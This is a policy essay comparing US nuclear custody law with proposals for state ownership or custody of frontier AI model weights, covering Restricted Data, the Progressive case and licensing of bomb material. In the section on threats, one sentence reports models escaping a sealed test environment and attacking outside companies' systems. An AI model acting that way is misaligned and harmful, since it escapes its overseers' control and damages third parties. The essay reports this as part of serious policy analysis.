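# Nuclear custody as a model for state ownership of frontier AI models

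## Model weights, nuclear custody and the question of state ownership

Nuclear custody is the set of laws and practices by which the United States government holds its nuclear weapons, the material used in them and the information on how to build them. It is based on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954. Since 2024, officials and commentators have proposed that the government treat frontier models, the most capable AI models, in a similar way, with proposals ranging from better security to state ownership. Because these proposals rely on the nuclear precedent, their merit depends on how well nuclear controls have worked and whether AI models are similar enough to nuclear weapons for the same controls to work.

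Commentators are pressing the nuclear comparison now partly because AI developers have made it themselves. Daalder's *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that the strongest systems may soon resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than airplanes. The other reason is a dispute over military use between Anthropic and the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts how this dispute made private control of the models a public issue in early 2026.

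People who accept the analogy disagree about what follows from it. Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, wants the government to own AI, as does Ackerman (2026) in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear comparisons have crowded out other comparisons and are misdirecting AI policy. Amodei himself wrote in June 2026 that the best comparison at the current stage is with cars, airplanes and drugs, which private firms make and sell once the products pass a regulator's tests.

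### What weights are, and what a thief gets

A trained AI model is, physically, a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights a little after each error, until the output is good. To run the model, software turns a user's request into numbers, puts them through a long series of calculations with the weights, and produces the next fragment of text (a "token", a bit shorter than a word on average). The architecture specifies which calculations happen in which order. The weights hold what the model learned in training, so it can run without the training data.

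A thief who copies a model's weights gets a working model without having to train it. The thief still needs computing power and the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the structure of the weights. The research organization RAND (2024) compared what it takes to train a model with what it takes to run one. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took the equivalent of thousands of years of computing on a single graphics chip, at a reported cost of $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or under seven dollars for a million words. These figures date from 2024, and a thief may still need specialized hardware to run a large model, but nothing since then suggests that the gap between training and running a model has closed.

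A company that serves a model over the internet can monitor what users ask for and cut off those who ask for help with a cyberattack. Someone with his own copy of the weights can use the model without this oversight, and can train it further to change how it behaves.

Counting warheads will reveal a theft, but counting copies of model weights will not, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Data traffic may reveal the theft instead, since frontier models run to terabytes and, as RAND notes, their size makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. After a theft, nobody can be sure of recovering every copy, because the thief can make more. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports of leaks from Meta in 2023 and from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

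Some developers publish their weights on purpose. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, defines open-weight models as those whose weights anyone can download and modify, and reports that most of the capable ones are Chinese. Custody can't help with these models because, as RAND observes, there is no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public. Open models also limit what custody of closed ones can achieve. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capability. If that estimate is right and the gap is similar in other areas, custody of a closed model protects a lead of only several months.

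RAND focuses on weights rather than architectures or training data partly because the weights condense everything that went into training, and partly because they are easier to protect. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many people need to know it to do their jobs. Training data often come from public sources. The weights are a large file, and most people who work with a model never need to read all of it.

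### Ownership, custody and use authority

Arguments about who should "hold" a model tend to conflate three relations that people in the nuclear field distinguish. Ownership is legal title. Custody is possession of a thing and responsibility for guarding it. Use authority is the right to decide when, and for what purpose, anyone may use it.

The United States owns the nuclear bombs stored in vaults on Air Force bases, and the armed forces have custody of them. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook on the stockpile, equates custody with responsibility for controlling the transfer and movement of a weapon and access to it. Before a bomb reaches a base, custody belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that builds the weapons, transports them and eventually takes them apart. Only the President, not the armed forces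 or the NNSA, may decide to use a bomb.

In June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Dada, in *How Europe must respond to America’s AI warning shot*, calls this the first time a government has forced the withdrawal of a frontier model already on public release. The order restricted who could use the models without giving the government ownership or custody of the weights.

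A few months earlier, the government had tried to gain use authority by another route. According to jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the Department of War threatened in February to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives the President powers over private industry, to make Anthropic change its terms of service. It eventually designated the company a supply chain risk.

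A state can also take ownership without custody. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* discusses a state stake of 1, 2 or 5 percent in an AI company, perhaps through a public wealth fund. The state might then collect dividends, but it would not guard the model weights.

Protection against theft depends on custody rather than ownership. If the state bought an AI company but kept the same servers, staff and access rules, the weights would be as easy to steal as before.

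### The parts of the nuclear regime

The American controls fall into five parts:

- Secrecy of information: in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the title that contains the Atomic Energy Act, Congress placed all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on the production of bomb material or its use for energy, in a category called Restricted Data, where they stay unless the government removes them.
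- Control of material: the act's statement of purposes, which govinfo (the federal government's publishing service) reproduces, provides for government control of plutonium, enriched uranium and other "special nuclear material", "whether owned by the Government or others".
- Guarding of weapons: the Department of Defense's standard is to deny unauthorized access and, if that fails, to take any action necessary to regain control immediately.
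- Rules for people: whenever anyone has access to a weapon, at least two screened people who understand the task must be present, each able to spot a wrong move by the other.
- Locks on the weapon: a permissive action link, a coded device in or attached to the weapon system, blocks arming or launch until someone enters the right code.

Weights do not fit neatly under any one of these. They are information, so they can leak through a single copy, as a bomb design can. But they are also expensive to produce and awkward to move, a little like plutonium, and unlike a design, nobody can memorize them. The guarding standard applies least well to weights, because half of it concerns recovering a stolen weapon, and troops cannot retake a file that the thief has already copied.

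### Four threats

The custodian of a dangerous asset faces four threats, and a control that works well against one can be useless against another.

Most people who call for the state to step in have theft by outsiders in mind, such as a foreign intelligence service or criminal group breaking into a company's network or buildings. RAND grades defenses on five security levels according to the strength of the attacker they can stop. It is hard to say how often such attackers succeed against AI companies. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin judges it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies and so has fuller access to frontier models than Washington does, but he documents no theft. The lack of public evidence is not very reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast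 majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. One reader of Daalder's essay objected that copies are already loose and little remains to safeguard, which is true of open weights but a guess about the leading closed models.

Insiders are people with legitimate access who steal, leak or misuse what they can reach. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about a good deal, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Moving the weights into a government building would replace the company's insiders with the government's, which helps only if the government screens and monitors its people better or gives fewer of them access to the weights. Most work with a model does not require reading the full weights, so any custodian, including a company, can limit nearly everyone to an interface that answers queries and resists copying.

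Unauthorized use is different because the asset stays with its holder, who uses it without permission, as when a bomber crew arms a weapon without orders. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) applies the term "use control" to measures that allow authorized use while preventing or delaying unauthorized use. The AI equivalents would be an administrator who runs a model for a private scheme, or an agency that receives a copy for one mission and uses it for another. Misuse of a model looks harder to police than misuse of a bomb. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so any attempt to arm one without orders stands out at once. A model in service answers requests all day, and an illegitimate request may look much like the legitimate ones around it.

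The last threat is abuse by the state that is the lawful custodian, when a bad order comes through the proper channels. Nuclear locks and codes give no protection against this, since their designers meant them to carry out a President's command reliably and to stop everyone else's. Gibbons describes the resulting unease, noting that members of Congress have introduced a bill to limit the President's power to launch first and that polls find most Americans uncomfortable with sole authority. Gibbons also notes that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to make the decision.

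The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend an AI developer's flagship product with little warning. Tech Policy Press warns that bad nationalization could turn AI into a tool for surveillance or ideological control. RAND's analysis of weight theft mostly assumes a foreign thief, but it cautions that companies will find their weights much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations.

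Private custody is not necessarily safe from abuse of power. Gibbons points out that the heads of the AI companies are also single individuals whose decisions could eventually harm millions. Still, guards, screening and locks strengthen the control of whoever commands them. If that person is the danger, better custody makes things worse, and the remedy has to come from elsewhere, such as a legislature, a court or a second person whose consent the law requires.

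Each of these threats involves a person using or stealing a model, but models have recently done harm without human direction. Daalder recounts Anthropic's disclosure in the summer of 2026 that its models had escaped a sealed testing environment three times and attacked the systems of companies not involved in the tests. The closest nuclear parallel is accidental detonation, which weapon designers treat as a safety problem, separate from security. Custody rules determine who may run a model but do much less to control what it does once it is running, and a government that took custody of the weights would inherit that problem.

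### What "state custody" can mean

The phrase can mean anything from the government guarding a copy of the weights while the company keeps its own to a ban on private possession. The word "nationalization" can also obscure as much as it clarifies, according to The Cairo Review. Sorting the possibilities by who owns the weights, who guards them and who decides on their use makes the differences easier to see. Two of the arrangements below, orders on use and a minority shareholding, involve no state custody, but both come up in the same debate.

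| Arrangement | Who owns the weights | Who guards them | Who decides on use | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government orders on use | Company | Company | Company, within the orders | The June 2026 order to Anthropic |
| Minority state shareholding | Company, which the state owns in part | Company | Company | The small stakes that Tech Policy Press discusses |
| Licensed custody | Company | Company, under security rules that the state inspects and enforces | Company, within the license | Special nuclear material in private hands |
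| Guarded government copy | Usually the company | Company and state, each for its own copy | Company and state, each for its own copy | None among weapons, since a bomb cannot be in two places |
| Sole state possession | State | State | State | Nuclear weapons |

A government copy of a model's weights gives officials access that no company can switch off. It doesn't protect the company's copies, and it gives thieves another target. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes finding additional, less secure copies. Licensed custody strengthens security around the existing copies but doesn't give the government its own.

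Sole possession by the state is the arrangement closest to nuclear custody, but also the most awkward in practice. A warhead can deter from storage, while a commercial model is useful only when it is running. RAND notes that ordinary uses require the model to be online nearly all the time, which limits how far anyone can isolate it. A state that banned private possession would therefore have to run the service itself for the businesses and people who now depend on it, or shut it down.

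## The Atomic Energy Act and information that is secret from birth

Congress created Restricted Data, a category of nuclear information, in 1946. Any fact that fits the statutory definition is secret from the moment someone discovers it, whether that person works in a weapons laboratory or at home. Most other government secrets gain legal protection only when an official decides that releasing a document would harm the country and marks it. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" or "born classified", though neither phrase appears in the statute.

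Secrecy from birth looks like the easiest nuclear control to carry over to AI, because model weights are also information. If Congress extended it to AI, a company's weights would have legal protection from the first day of training, before any official had seen the model.

### How nuclear information became secret by default

Physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before the government asked them to. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* recounts how Leo Szilard and other physicists in the United States held back several papers on fission in 1940. One of them showed that graphite would work well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, ruled it out and spent the rest of the war short of heavy water, the alternative. But according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification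 of Private Ideas* (1980), a young Soviet physicist named G. N. Flyorov noticed in 1942 that leading American physicists no longer appeared in the journals. He concluded that the Americans had made nuclear research secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a Soviet bomb.

In December 1945, Senator Brien McMahon introduced the bill that became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. His first draft favored free circulation of basic science and let the government restrict only "related technical information". Over four months of hearings, during which news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada, McMahon's committee gave up trying to separate the two. It changed the title of the bill's section on information from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and defined Restricted Data as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable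 material, or using that material to generate power. The only exception was data that the new Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the bomb program, decided it could publish without "adversely affecting the common defense and security".

In their report, the senators called the secrets matters of science that other nations "can and will discover", and they thought the protection grew weaker by the day. But the definition made secrecy the default. The commission inherited hundreds of thousands of wartime documents and had to review virtually every one before releasing it. More than a year passed before it released much.

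By 1953 companies wanted to build power reactors but lacked access to the technology, so in 1954 Congress rewrote the act. It kept the definition of Restricted Data almost intact, adding weapon design by name, but changed the test for release. Section 142 required the commission to declassify whatever it could publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security", and to keep its secrets under continuous review. Quist considers the old test severe, whereas "undue risk" left room for judgment and was meant to release more information. From 1955 private firms could get permits to use Restricted Data in civilian work if they accepted the commission's security rules. Data on the military use of weapons could also be moved into a category later named Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified but open to soldiers with an ordinary military clearance.

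The House bill also had a clause that would have ended an item's secrecy after three years unless the commission specifically found that security still required it. Congress dropped the clause, so Restricted Data has no expiry date.

Ordinary classification rests on presidential orders, under which nothing is secret until an authorized official decides that it is. Officials also have little power over private work. President Carter's 1978 order barred them from classifying the results of nongovernmental research that used no classified information, unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in the results. Restricted Data has no such limit. Quist points out that the definition covers information whether or not the government owns or controls it. In 1998, however, the Department of Energy, which had inherited the commission's secrets, began requiring by regulation that the secretary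 or deputy secretary decide personally, in writing, before the department classifies privately generated information as Restricted Data. The first such decision, in June 2001, concerned a laser process for separating isotopes.

### Offenses and injunctions

The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* makes it a crime to pass on documents, sketches, plans, instruments or any other "information involving or incorporating Restricted Data" with a guilty state of mind. The table lists that offense, with the penalties in FindLaw's *Communication of Restricted Data*, next to the offenses in the U.S. Code's *Receipt of Restricted Data* and *Disclosure of Restricted Data*. The fine for insiders is the one Representative Paul McCloskey cited in 1980.

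| Offense | What the prosecution must prove about the accused's mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison |
| Communicating Restricted Data | Reason to believe that someone will use it to that effect | Ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
| Acquiring Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison |
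| Disclosure by a current or former insider to an unauthorized person | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data is Restricted Data | $2,500 fine (1980) |

Government scientists can therefore break the law without meaning any harm, while private citizens generally can't. McCloskey reported that Justice Department and FBI officials saw little hope of convicting private citizens, because twelve jurors would have to agree on what the accused intended or had reason to believe.

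Zhang and Henderson note in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction against anyone who "is about to" violate the act. The government then has to persuade one judge before publication, instead of twelve jurors afterwards.

### Did Congress mean to reach private research?

From the start, the commission acted as though the definition covered private citizens' ideas, but it avoided saying so for years. Richard Hewlett, the Department of Energy's chief historian, traced the doctrine in a study for the House Committee on Government Operations and found a long record of legal unease about it. In 1947 the Attorney General told the commission that there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover all atomic work, including private work, and suggested an amendment to remove any doubt. The commission sent his letter to the congressional committee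 on atomic energy, but nothing happened.

The question became practical around 1960, when several American companies wanted to develop the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium that might fit in a small, easily hidden plant. Private firms in Western Europe had done much of the recent research, so barring the American companies would have hurt them commercially without stopping the research. From 1964 to 1969 the commission tried to write a rule for Restricted Data that private companies produced on their own.

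Wayne Barrett, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, thought Congress would have granted so drastic a power explicitly if it had meant to. The New York City Bar Association argued that private data had not been a clearly identified issue in 1946 or 1954, because important private research began only after the 1954 act. It also argued that the proposed rule would violate the First Amendment. The commission revised the rule several times and then dropped it. It went back to signing contracts, with no money changing hands, in which firms agreed to keep their own work secret.

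Hewlett's study contains one piece of contrary evidence. In 1946 Secretary of War Robert Patterson told McMahon's committee that the Espionage Act did not cover military information that private persons discovered or developed. So the senators had heard about the gap before they wrote the words "all data". But there is no sign that they debated whether those words should bind a private inventor who had never seen a government secret.

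For three decades nobody tested the law in court, because people complied with the commission's requests. In 1950 the commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. Quist reports that the magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies with permits for centrifuge research stopped the work when the commission asked them to.

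### United States v. The Progressive

Howard Morland was a freelance writer and former Air Force pilot who had taken a few undergraduate science courses. In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-leaning monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, asked him to write about government secrecy, and he set out to show how a hydrogen bomb works. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) reports that over six months he interviewed Energy Department officials, visited weapon plants and museums, read the *Congressional Record* and questioned physicists. He had no access to classified documents.

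DeVolpi and three colleagues, all physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, reviewed the draft for the magazine. They found serious technical errors and a couple of ideas that were new to them, though they thought any competent physicist who worked on the problem would reach the same ideas. The draft gave no sizes, proportions or precise shapes, and they judged that a country starting from it would still have needed a multibillion-dollar program. They were hardly neutral, since Morland had consulted two of them and they later submitted testimony in the case. But they had also told the magazine to revise the article heavily, and one of them worried that it might prompt weapons research that would not otherwise have started.

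At the end of February 1979 the Department of Energy received the draft from two sources. A reviewer's copy had reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who gave it to the department after the editors refused his plea not to print it. The editors also sent in the article themselves and asked the department to check its accuracy. The department replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and on March 9 the government obtained a temporary restraining order.

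The government's lawyers argued that even Morland's original work would be Restricted Data, because Congress had made such information "classified at birth". The government therefore did not need to show that he had seen a secret document. Its lawyers conceded that much of the science was public, but said the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". On this theory, a person could create Restricted Data by combining public facts.

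American courts rarely allow a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of decisions on Vietnam. But Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against *The Progressive* on March 26. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and many skilled people. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster by offering "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He considered the Pentagon Papers mainly historical, and compared Morland's technical details to wartime troop movements, the classic example of information a court may suppress. He also held that the statute was neither vague nor overbroad.

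The injunction lasted about six months. Chuck Hansen, a California programmer and amateur student of nuclear weapons, thought the department was holding Morland to a stricter standard than its own scientists, who had published a good deal. In late August he argued this in an 18-page letter to members of Congress and several newspapers. The letter contained substantially the same information as the article. The government got an order against a student paper in Berkeley on September 15. The next day the *Madison Press Connection*, which was not on the government's list of recipients, printed the letter. On September 17 the Justice Department dropped both suits as moot.

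In September 1980 the parties settled. The court released about 95 percent of the sealed papers, the government promised not to prosecute anyone, and the magazine had to pay its own legal costs of about $250,000. The appeals court had heard argument but never ruled, so no higher court decided in this case whether the government can treat a private citizen's own deductions as Restricted Data, or whether the First Amendment allows it. Warren did not discuss the born-secret doctrine by name, and his ruling binds no other court.

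The lawsuit also helped confirm what the government wanted to hide. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, said in a public affidavit that Morland had the basic principles of the weapon generally right. A government consultant said the article went far beyond anything already in print. Before the suit, a foreign weapons designer would have had to guess whether Morland, a freelance writer, was right.

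The Department of Energy called the outcome a success because two courts had enforced the act, but the House Committee on Government Operations warned that, if nobody was ever prosecuted, the department might be left with a "virtually unenforceable" statute. At the committee's hearings, McCloskey asked the department's deputy general counsel, Eric Fygi, whether the threat of the law was a more useful weapon than the law itself. Fygi answered that this "may very well be true". Critics faced the threat too. When scientists at Argonne wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain that the government had itself released secrets during the case, the department classified their letter. It declassified it eleven months later, the day before the House hearing on the subject.

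### The attempt to extend the idea to cryptography

While the *Progressive* case was under way, the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, wanted something similar for cryptography. University researchers had begun to publish serious work on codes in the 1970s, and the agency feared that their results would help foreign governments improve their ciphers or would expose methods that the United States used. In 1977 two of its officials suggested to the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, that a presidential directive gave the agency control over all cryptographic work. The foundation's staff had already checked and found no such directive for research. One of the officials remarked that they "would have to get a law passed".

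The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, said much the same in public. In a 1978 interview with *Science*, he indicated that the agency would like powers resembling those of the Atomic Energy Commission. A few months later he complained in a speech that no law limited the publication of private cryptographic work inside the United States. The agency did have limited power under the Invention Secrecy Act, which let it have the Patent Office block a patent application and forbid disclosure. In 1978 it used this power against George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, over a cipher device that had already appeared in open literature. After press coverage, a senior review board inside the agency decided that the order was unwarranted.

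After nine months on the question, the House committee found no law or policy that gave the agency control over private cryptography, and "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in the field were born classified. It warned, however, that they might come to be treated that way through regulation or informal agreement if Congress did nothing. When the committee reported in December 1980, the agency still lacked the power it wanted. Inman had turned to voluntary arrangements, and a group of academics and officials was discussing whether researchers should submit papers for review before publication.

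Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, told the committee that strong public codes might reduce the agency's foreign intelligence, but that the United States, as the world's most computerized country, had the most to lose from weak ones. Many private citizens had a use for good encryption, and secrecy would have left them less secure. His argument applies better to AI than to bombs, since few private citizens have a use for a hydrogen bomb design, while defenders want models that find software flaws as much as attackers do.

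### Could a model's weights be Restricted Data already?

Zhang and Henderson, who work on AI and law at Princeton, argue that the existing act may already cover some models. A model that outputs instructions for building a nuclear weapon may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled them from public sources, as Morland did. The weights themselves might be born secret if they contain extractable nuclear design information. Zhang and Henderson apply this mainly to open models, because a developer that has published its weights can hardly filter what users do with them. A company that keeps its weights private can block dangerous answers, so perhaps only the outputs would be secret.

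That distinction makes more sense for the offense of communicating Restricted Data than for the definition of it. Information falls under the definition because of its subject, however securely it is kept. If bomb design information can be retrieved from a model's weights, filtering the model's answers limits what the company passes on to the public but does not remove the information from the weights. Read literally, the act could then treat a closed developer as a holder of Restricted Data, and giving the weights to engineers without clearances could count as communicating it.

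On intent, Zhang and Henderson observe that Judge Warren seems to have inferred "reason to believe" from the article's content once he had found it potentially harmful. A court that followed him could draw the same inference about a model, especially if the developer had warned about the danger. They cite Anthropic's October 2024 statement that its models were getting substantially closer to posing real chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The effect of such a ruling would be perverse, because a developer that tested its models and published the results would be easier to sue than one that did no testing.

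Zhang and Henderson see a "high chance" of liability for a model that assembles such an answer from public sources. That seems too strong, because the main precedent is an injunction that no appeals court reviewed, in a case the government abandoned, and in 1980 the Justice Department did not think it could convict private citizens. A developer would also struggle to know whether it was breaking the law. Only someone who knows the secret can judge whether a model's account of a warhead is correct, and an official who confirms the answer gives away the same thing Brown's affidavit did. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and set up a clear process for testing models, particularly before developers release open weights, which they cannot take back.

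They end by doubting whether controls on information are the right tool, and suggest that governments might do better to intervene downstream. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 already took this approach. Its inspectors check that nuclear material does not go into weapons, but they do not try to restrict knowledge.

### What a law declaring all frontier weights secret would do

The current Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear subjects. It does not cover a model that can break into computer networks but contains no secret information about warheads, however dangerous that model may be. Placing every frontier model under the same kind of custody as nuclear weapons would therefore require a new statute with a broader premise than Zhang and Henderson's. They argue that weights may be secret because of particular facts inside them, whereas the new law would make weights secret because of what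 the model can do.

Congress would have to define which AI models are secret from birth. In 1946 it could define secret information by its subject, atomic energy. A frontier model has no particular subject, so the definition would probably rest on the computing power used in training or on test results. Either measure goes out of date quickly. If open models stay only months behind the best closed ones, a fixed threshold would soon cover models no better than those anyone can download. An agency would have to keep declassifying old models, and the Atomic Energy Commission's early record gives little reason to expect this to happen quickly.

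Automatic classification would have some value for AI models. Developers learn what a model can do only by testing it, often weeks after the weights exist, and an ordinary classification order would come after that testing. A definition based on planned computing power would apply from the start of training, so it would cover a half-finished model that a thief could take before anyone had evaluated it.

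The statute would probably stop American companies from publishing frontier weights, and would do so more effectively than the old act stopped Morland. Hansen could put the same concepts into a letter because they were short enough to explain and he could work them out from public reading. Nobody can reconstruct terabytes of weights that way. An injunction against a company that planned to publish would keep the weights secret unless someone leaked the file. It is unclear whether a court would regard weights as speech and so apply the rule against prior restraint.

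Sales of the weights would also end, or would need a permit like those the commission issued from 1955. This restriction would cover copies licensed to other firms or installed on foreign customers' machines. A company could keep selling access over the internet only if Congress exempted the model's answers. The nuclear definition has no similar exemption for reactor or weapon information, because it covers "all data".

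The law would affect foreign staff most directly. The 1954 act requires a government background investigation before anyone gets access to Restricted Data. If the same rule applied to model weights, it would shut out engineers who could not get a clearance, probably including most foreign nationals. It would go further than the June 2026 order against Anthropic because it would apply to every frontier developer all the time. Keeping most staff away from the raw weights would reduce the disruption, but much research on how models work, including safety research, requires access to them.

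Nuclear scientists complained about this kind of problem in the 1950s. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told Congress in 1957 that nobody outside the declassification office knew for certain what was still secret, so outsiders were afraid to publish original ideas. A law on model weights could be clearer, since a file is easier to identify than an idea. But it would be less clear about what researchers write after studying the file, and officials could use that uncertainty against critics, as the Department of Energy did with the letter to Senator Glenn.

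In 1964 the commission's staff rejected a ban on private parties sharing or receiving centrifuge data because it would have raised too sharply the question of whether the government was taking property without compensation. One of the commission's lawyers believed the government would owe nothing, but no court settled the matter. Frontier weights are the main product of very valuable companies, which would have strong reason to sue.

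The law would do less against a foreign intelligence service. A spy who steals weights already faces prosecution if caught, and harsher penalties would not make a server harder to break into. Soviet agents copied the Manhattan Project's designs even though the project was secret from its first day. A legal duty of secrecy might push careless companies to protect their weights better, but the improvement would come from the security rules and inspections that accompanied it.

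An equally good model trained by another developer in the United States would also be secret from birth. The statute could not prevent a developer in another country from training one, because American law would not apply there, much as it did not apply to the European centrifuge firms. People would also keep the models they have already downloaded. Floyd Abrams, a lawyer for the press, told the House committee that the government could not effectively have public material "rebottled as a secret".

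Imitation would be harder still to control. A rival with an ordinary account can send a model many thousands of questions and train another model on the answers, which engineers call distillation. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but the rival never obtains the weights and so breaks no rule about them. The provider can watch for this and close accounts without any secrecy law. To stop the practice by statute, Congress would have to make the answers secret too, and the company would then have nothing to sell to the public.

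## Bomb material: federal ownership, private licences and accounting

The Atomic Energy Act controlled bomb material as well as information. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are hard to make, and Congress made the government their only owner. This is the closest American precedent for state ownership of model weights. Exclusive federal ownership lasted eighteen years, after which Congress let private companies own the material under federal rules.

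Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share. Uranium with 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched, and weapon designers prefer about 90 percent.

### From federal title to private ownership

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the Atomic Energy Commission title to all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, including any produced later. Existing owners were entitled to just compensation. The commission also owned every plant that made the material, except research facilities too small to produce a bomb's worth in a reasonable time. It could lend material to researchers, doctors and companies, who had custody but not ownership. It could never lend one applicant enough to build a weapon, and it had to take material back from anyone who ignored its safety standards.

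In 1946 the government had almost nobody to buy out, because it had paid for the wartime plants and held nearly everything they had made. A similar law for frontier AI would instead cover models that private companies built and already sell access to.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies own reactors but not the fuel, and declared federal title "essential to the common defense and security". A reactor operator leased its uranium from the Atomic Energy Commission. The reactor turned some of the uranium into plutonium, which the government also owned, and the government paid the operator a fair price for making it. The licence barred the operator from building a weapon and made it liable for any damage. The government could take the material back in a war or national emergency.

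Cost was a large part of the reason for letting companies into the nuclear industry. In *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, Eisenhower (1954) wanted the "initiative and resources of private industry" and expected the change to eventually relieve taxpayers of the "enormous cost" of the commercial side of atomic energy. But the government still financed part of every private reactor as long as it owned all the fuel.

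Congress ended the monopoly in August 1964 with *Public Law 88-489* (1964), the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act. It repealed the finding that federal title was essential and gave up title to material the government owned only because of the mandatory ownership rule. Companies could now own the material if they had a licence. The commission could still lease fuel to new power-reactor customers until the end of 1970, and existing leases had to end by mid-1973. From 1969, companies could also pay the commission to enrich their own uranium in its plants, which remained government property.

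Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called the ownership rule "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". He argued that the government could control the material without owning it, and didn't claim that the material had become less dangerous. The new law left the commission's regulatory powers intact, and the government kept the power to requisition material if it paid for it.

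### Private plants and a prescribed attacker

Two private plants, in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Erwin, Tennessee, now hold bomb-grade uranium in bulk. Both belong to BWX Technologies and work on fuel for the Navy's reactors. The WISE Uranium Project, which tracks the industry, lists a contract for Nuclear Fuel Services, which runs the Erwin plant, to dilute 20.2 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for use in power reactors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that a terrorist group could make a crude bomb from about 25 kilograms, and at that rate the contract covers enough for about 800 bombs.

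The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the licensing of private plants in 1975, defines the kind of attacker that operators must be able to defeat, known as the design basis threat. For theft of bomb material, this is a well-trained group that is willing to kill or die, carries automatic weapons and explosives, may strike from several directions at once and may have an insider's help. The threat also includes cyberattacks. The commission keeps the exact number of attackers and their weapons secret from the public.

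About every three years, the commission also tests the guards with a mock assault, in which a trained team with simulated weapons tries to reach its target while the plant's guards try to stop it. If the guards fail, the operator has to fix the weakness. AI developers could copy this fairly easily by having government hackers try to steal the weights. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) includes such tests in the strictest of its options.

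The rules on which attackers a licensee must defend against are harder to copy. The commission excuses reactor operators from defending against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government, because that is the job of the armed forces. For model weights, though, foreign intelligence services are the most important attackers, and soldiers can't protect a company's servers from foreign hackers the way they protect a reactor from a foreign army. A licence for weights would have to hold companies to a standard that reactor operators don't face, or the government would have to take over part of the defence.

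### Government plants with private staff

The government owns the land, buildings and material at the nuclear weapon laboratories, and contractors employ the staff. Congress authorized this arrangement in 1946. Contractors needed the Atomic Energy Commission's permission to subcontract, and had to accept frequent inspections and obey its security rules. The President decided each year how much bomb material to make. The University of California ran Los Alamos, which designed the first bombs, from 1943. A group that includes the university took over the contract in 2018.

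The state has more leverage over such a contractor than over a licensee. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, reported in their *Review of Accountability Controls* (1967) that the commission could require a particular system for tracking material at its own plants, but mostly made suggestions to private plants working for a fixed price. The commission's January 1966 guidance to inspectors allowed private plants lapses that might be unacceptable at a government plant, because private operators had to pay for any material they lost.

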